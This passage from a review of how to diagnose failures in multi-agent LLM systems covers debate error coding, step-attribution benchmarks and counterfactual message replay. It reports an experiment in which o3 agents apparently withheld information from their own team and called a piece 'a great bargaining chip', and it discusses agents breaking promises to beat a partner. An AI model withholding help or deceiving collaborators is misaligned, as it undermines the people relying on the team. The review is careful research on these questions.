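The debate study by Pitre and colleagues shows how much these problems can matter. They ran 7,300 debates among LLM agents. Of these, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and they coded the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round. Three people annotated 200 of these failures, first in their own words and then with the study's labels. Of the errors they described in their own words, 93.4% fitted one of the detailed labels. The automatic labels matched the labels the annotators agreed on well, with an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 is 1 when a coder finds every label and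 adds no wrong ones). But the annotators knew that every debate had failed, so this agreement doesn't rule out hindsight bias.

The comparison group was the 500 successful debates mentioned earlier. Outcome-blind coding found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The rates below exclude programming tasks, and the last column is calculated from those rates.

| Error | Successes | Failures | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if not found |
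|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% | 3.5 | 0.36 |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% | 7.5 | 0.43 |

If an evaluator starts with even odds of failure, finding a reasoning error leaves the probability at 50%, while finding persistent wrong framing raises it to 88%. Finding no recovery failure is even more informative, lowering the probability to about 9%.

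These ratios probably overstate what the codes reveal, because Pitre and colleagues coded the successes with a prompt that left the outcome open and the failures with one that presupposed failure. Communication errors, a minor category, appeared in 34.6% of successes but only 18.4% of failures. Pitre and colleagues attribute this gap to the outcome-blind prompt, which picked up small lapses that the other prompt missed. They therefore interpret only large gaps.

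Some labels are also defined partly by the outcome. One applies when agents notice a disagreement but do not turn it into a correct final answer. A debate that ended correctly can almost never receive this label, so the label's likelihood ratio would be high even if failed and successful debates were otherwise identical.

A smaller comparison in the same study avoids most of these problems. For each of 152 questions, it pairs a debate that ended correctly with one that did not. A model coded all 304 debates without knowing the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect debates, so the ratio falls from 3.5 to about 1. The comparison removed differences in difficulty by matching questions, removed hindsight by coding blind, and used a more explicit definition, but the study doesn't show how much each change contributed. The comparison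 didn't include persistent wrong framing, so the ratio of 7.5 hasn't been tested this way.

The order of events doesn't establish the cause either. Agents were more likely to ignore a tool's result after agreeing too early, but they were also more likely to agree too early after ignoring a tool's result.

The researchers got better evidence by changing the agents' setup. On two sets of questions that required several facts, giving agents access to documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Premature consensus and wrong framing also became rarer, so a lack of evidence may have caused both the bad debates and the wrong answers. In another comparison, a supervisor made groups switch back and forth between answers less often but did not significantly reduce the failure rate. Switching was twice as common in failures as in successes (28.7% against 14.4%), but it may have been only a symptom.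 The supervisors may also have introduced errors that cancelled out the benefit.

### Blaming one agent and one step

An evaluator can look for the error that decided the outcome instead of counting errors. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) formally states the usual definition of a decisive error. The evaluator corrects what one agent did at one step of a failed run and lets the run continue from there. If the run now succeeds, that agent and step were decisive. If several steps pass this test, researchers by convention choose the earliest.

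Zhang and colleagues released the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, in 2025. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from two agent systems, each with one decisive step marked, and the best model originally found that step in only about 14% of cases. Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4% of short runs, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did best on long runs, finding it in 39.3%. Their percentages imply a test set of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Claude Opus 4.8 found the step in 11 of the 28 long runs.

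Part of the remaining error may come from the benchmark, Who&When, which records what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause from those logs in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. They built a new benchmark of 220 failures, TraceElephant, with full inputs and software for rerunning each case. With the full record, a model identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and other background information, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the model rerun the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more of the 220 cases.

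Experts also agree less about which step caused a failure than about which agent did. In the first round of annotation for TraceElephant, before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. A model's score against such labels partly measures how closely its answers match the annotators' judgment.

The definition can also change which agent is blamed. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so the usual convention blames the first agent. Chen and colleagues instead blame the agent at the earliest point where failure became inevitable. Here that is the checker, because the mistake was still recoverable until then. Taken literally, this criterion is rarely met until late in a run, because agents' output varies randomly and a lucky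 recovery nearly always remains possible. In practice, the annotators have to judge who was responsible for catching the mistake.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that several attributions can be valid at once. Three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

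The argument is convincing up to a point, since even the counterfactual test can pick out several steps. But when only one expert marked a step, that expert may also have been mistaken, or the other two may have missed it. If the run succeeds after the step is corrected and the system is rerun, the one expert was probably right.

Most automatic methods don't run that test. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for instance, a model reads the log and estimates which correction would have reversed the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, that does rerun the system. To build it, researchers replayed the start of each run, inserted one error and let the agents continue, which produced 12,326 cases with a known fault. The cause is certain in these cases, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes itself.

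An evaluator could also ask the agents who was at fault. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, tried this on Who&When cases and on medical and trading systems with inserted faults. Agents that first reviewed the run alone and then voted privately did better than a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When they read one another's reviews before voting, they tended to converge on the same agent, often the wrong one. These agents had no obvious reason to accuse anyone falsely, but after a conflict, the agent that broke its promise might have one.

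### Unwilling or unable to share

Yadav and colleagues made the most direct attempt to distinguish agents that won't cooperate from agents that can't. In their experiment, o3 agents withheld information from their own team. The ten agents in each group hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. A public directory shows who holds what, and an agent keeps a piece after sending a copy.

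A simple program that always asks, answers and submits immediately completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds, which serves as the ceiling. The researchers then had software either make the requests, to test the agents' willingness to share, or send the replies, to test their competence.

The table also covers two of their remedies. One gave agents explicit instructions to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit as soon as possible. The other paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, compared with $10,000 for a finished task. The first three columns of figures below show output as a share of the ceiling. The last two show the change in completed tasks compared with ordinary runs.

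| Model | Ordinary runs | Software asks | Software answers | Explicit instructions | Payment for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +2% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +99% | +75% |
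| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | +21% | +10% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | +64% | +20% |

The clearest case is Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agents did well when software made requests for them and badly when they had to make their own, so they were willing to share but poor at asking. Three OpenAI models, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, showed the opposite pattern, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models actively withheld information.

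To look for confirmation, they ran a keyword search on 8,807 private thoughts that the agents wrote during the runs, looking for language about withholding, bargaining power or putting the agent's own tasks first. This language appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and less than 3% of every other model's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nobody had told it to bargain.

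Keyword errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the search is crude, since it counts "leverage" even when an agent only means "use". Yadav and colleagues describe the thoughts as reasoning that precedes the action, yet the sample reply in their prompt lists the actions before the thoughts. The thoughts may therefore explain choices the model had already written down.

### Does withholding explain o3-mini's results?

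Withholding alone does not easily explain the results for o3-mini. In ordinary runs, its agents answered 94.6% of requests, so they were apparently willing to share. But their output fell by about two-thirds when software made the requests instead.

| | Output (share of ceiling) | Requests answered | Finishable tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, ordinary runs | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
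| o3-mini, software asks | 17.2% | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| o3, ordinary runs | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% |
| o3, payment for sharing | 49.0% | 68.6% | 77.4% |

The lower rate of answers could matter more than it seems, because three of the four pieces are useless without the fourth. If an agent requested each of the four pieces once and the answers were independent, it would get all four 80% of the time at an answer rate of 94.6% (0.946⁴) and 34% of the time at 76.5% (0.765⁴). That alone would cut output from 50% to about 22% of the ceiling. But the software repeated its requests every round and sent them to every agent that held the piece, so a single refusal should have reduced output much less than this.

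Withholding also can't explain the last column. When software made the requests, o3-mini agents that held all four pieces submitted only 60.7% of the tasks they could finish. They completed about 35 tasks (an output of 17.2%), so they could have finished about 58. At their usual submission rate they would have completed 55, so failure to submit directly accounts for about 20 of the 68 tasks lost, or 30%. This failure is not a sign of selfishness, because an agent gains from submitting its own tasks.

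A simple lack of ability does not explain this either, since the same model submitted everything it could when software answered the requests. The automated requests may have taken up the agents' attention. The agents exchanged roughly 800 messages instead of 450 and finished a third as many tasks, which raised the number of messages per completed task from 4.4 to 23.3. If the requests did distract the agents, the intervention changed the behaviour it was supposed to measure.

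The private thoughts also fit this explanation better than deliberate withholding. The agents did very badly in the runs that o3-mini's thoughts came from, averaging 27.2 tasks compared with 102.8 in the ordinary runs. Yet only 0.1% of those thoughts contained the language of defection, such as mentions of leverage or withholding.

The study reports that o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests in its ordinary runs, but an appendix gives 70.5% for the same runs, with the same 102.8 tasks. If the lower figure is the comparable one, o3-mini was no less willing to answer when software made the requests. The study also reports that o3-mini's submission rate fell from 95.4% to 46.8% in groups of 20. This drop is not good evidence of overload, because 46.8% is the 187 tasks that these groups completed divided by 400, which is not the same measure as the 95.4%.

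The near-tripling of o3's output under the payment is similarly ambiguous. The share of requests its agents answered rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the share of finishable tasks they submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%. The number of finishable tasks and the share submitted each grew by a factor of about 1.7, so about half of the improvement came from submitting more of the finishable tasks, which the payment did not reward. The explicit instructions raised o3's output by 83% even though its agents answered a slightly smaller share of requests (56.5%, down from 60.1%).

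Unwillingness probably still played a large part in o3's failure, because o3 did so well when software answered requests and its agents wrote about bargaining so often. The evidence for this is much weaker for o3-mini. A useful further test would be to have software submit every finished task as well. Any remaining shortfall could then come only from how agents handled requests, although they might still overlook some without meaning to withhold anything.

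### Replaying the case with an edited message

Automating one side of an exchange replaces all of that side's messages. To test a single message, an evaluator can restore the situation just before it arrived, change the wording and let the agents continue. *DoVer* (2025) applies this approach to debugging by starting with a guess about which step caused the failure, editing that step and checking whether the result improves.

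To find out whether a message made cooperation fail, the evaluator has to edit it and let both agents respond afresh. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and then replays the user's later messages unchanged. This isolates the model's response to the edit, but a partner agent would often have answered the edited message differently.

The edit itself can take several forms. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four, which the table applies to agent A's announcement in the joint-work example.

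| Edit | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Replace A's hedged promise with a plain one | Whether the hedge put B off |
| Change of source | Show B the same words as a message from the user | Whether B distrusts A or the words |
| Placebo | Replace a passage with neutral text of the same length | Whether any change of text alters B's behaviour |
| Insertion | Add the hedge to a run that succeeded | Whether the hedge is enough to cause failure |

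Such edits can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which one model cooperated 6.9% of the time after a long history of play, but 97.4% of the time when the researchers replaced nearly all of the 80 recorded rounds with invented cooperative ones of matching length. In another experiment they cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as the model's own thought. A coder who looks only at the wording of a message would miss the effect of its apparent source.

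*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns each case many times and compares how often it ends badly, because a single replay proves little. The method can edit a step or redraw it by letting the same model choose again from the same situation.

Redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it, so an irrelevant greeting can appear to matter because the agents get another chance at the real decision. Shah's solution is to look for the last step where redrawing still makes a clear difference to the outcome, which is settled after that point.

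Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. Suppose B works alone only if A hedges and B also misreads the payoffs. Removing the hedge prevents the failure if the evaluator leaves the misreading in place, which makes the hedge look fully responsible, but it changes nothing if B reads the payoffs correctly. Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over all combinations of the other steps and would assign half the responsibility to each mistake. In a simulated case of this kind, his program gave 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps that caused the failure and about zero to a third step that played no part in it. He has validated the method only on simulated cases, where the right answer is known in advance.

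A replay is also useful only if it restores the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model. They saved 24 situations and restored each one five times in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The five copies always matched one another, but when tool failures were frequent, they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 situations because the saved file left out the position of the random number generator. When they saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final result was the same in all these runs, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. An evaluator should therefore replay the unedited case first and compare it with the original.

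Editing a message doesn't undo what agents have already done because of it. Suppose B released its server after reading A's hedge. If the evaluator changes the hedge to a firm promise and starts the replay after the release, B will see the promise but still have no server booking. The evaluator has to start the replay before B acted on the message, or restore the booking.

### A worked diagnosis of the joint-work failure

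The following example combines payoffs, codes and one intervention, and all its figures are invented. Suppose A writes, "I will work jointly, unless something urgent comes up," and B replies, "I will work jointly." A then works jointly, but B works alone.

1. **Payoffs.** The game is the stag hunt of table 1, so B does best to work jointly if it thinks A is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. In earlier failures with these payoffs, conflict turned out to be the cause in one case out of five, which gives starting odds of 1 to 4. The odds are below even, but not zero, because B might care more about beating A than about its own score.
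2. **Codes.** Two coders who know neither the payoffs nor the outcome mark B's message as a promise and A's as hedged. The log then shows that B broke its promise. With the earlier rates of 60% and 30%, this doubles the odds of conflict to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%.
3. **Ability.** B had access to the joint task and had finished a similar one the day before, so a competence failure is unlikely.
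4. **Prediction.** If B was afraid that A would back out, removing the hedge should make B more willing to work jointly. If B wanted to beat A, it should work alone whatever A promises, because that is the only way to finish ahead.
5. **Replay.** The evaluator runs three versions 100 times each.

| A's message | B works alone |
|---|---|
| Original | 70 of 100 |
| Hedge replaced with a neutral remark of the same length | 30 of 100 |
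| Hedge kept, another phrase changed | 68 of 100 |

Removing the hedge lowers the rate by 40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27 to 53). Changing a different phrase has almost no effect, so B was responding to the hedge rather than to the edit itself.

The evaluator still has to decide how strongly this favours miscoordination. Suppose that in test cases where researchers had set the agents' aims, removing a hedge produced a clear drop for 80% of the failures caused by miscoordination and 10% of those caused by conflict. A clear drop is then eight times as likely under miscoordination as under conflict, so the odds of conflict fall from 1:2 to 1:16, a probability of about 6%. The broken promise favoured conflict, but much more weakly.

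The replays also test a remedy. They show that a plainer promise from A would often, but not always, have been enough to prevent the failure. B still works alone in 30 of 100 runs without the hedge, and the evaluator would need to test another edit to find out why.

If removing the hedge had made no clear difference, the probability of that result, based on the same test cases, would be 20% under miscoordination and 90% under conflict. The odds of conflict would rise to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. That is too uncertain to act on, so the evaluator could change an incentive next.

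A good choice is to guarantee B 2 points, instead of the usual zero, if it works jointly and A does not. If *p* is again B's estimate of the probability that A will work jointly, joint work now earns B an average of 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. In table 1, working alone earns 2 + *p*, so joint work is better for B whenever *p* is above zero. In the prisoner's dilemma of table 2, working alone earns 2 + 3*p* and remains better. The guarantee therefore removes B's reason to fear working jointly but not the temptation to work alone. If B wants to beat A, the guarantee would not persuade it to work jointly either, because B can still finish ahead only by working alone.

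If B understands the guarantee and still works alone, fear is a poor explanation. If it switches to joint work, fear was probably why it worked alone before, even if its earlier messages suggested that it meant to cheat.

A last replay can show how B's promise affected A. The evaluator deletes the promise from what A sees and lets A choose again. If A now usually works alone, the promise had led A to risk cooperating. A lost 2 points as a result, because it gets nothing if it cooperates while B works alone, and 2 if both work alone. But the pair would have failed to cooperate even without the promise, so the promise would explain A's loss but not the failure to cooperate.
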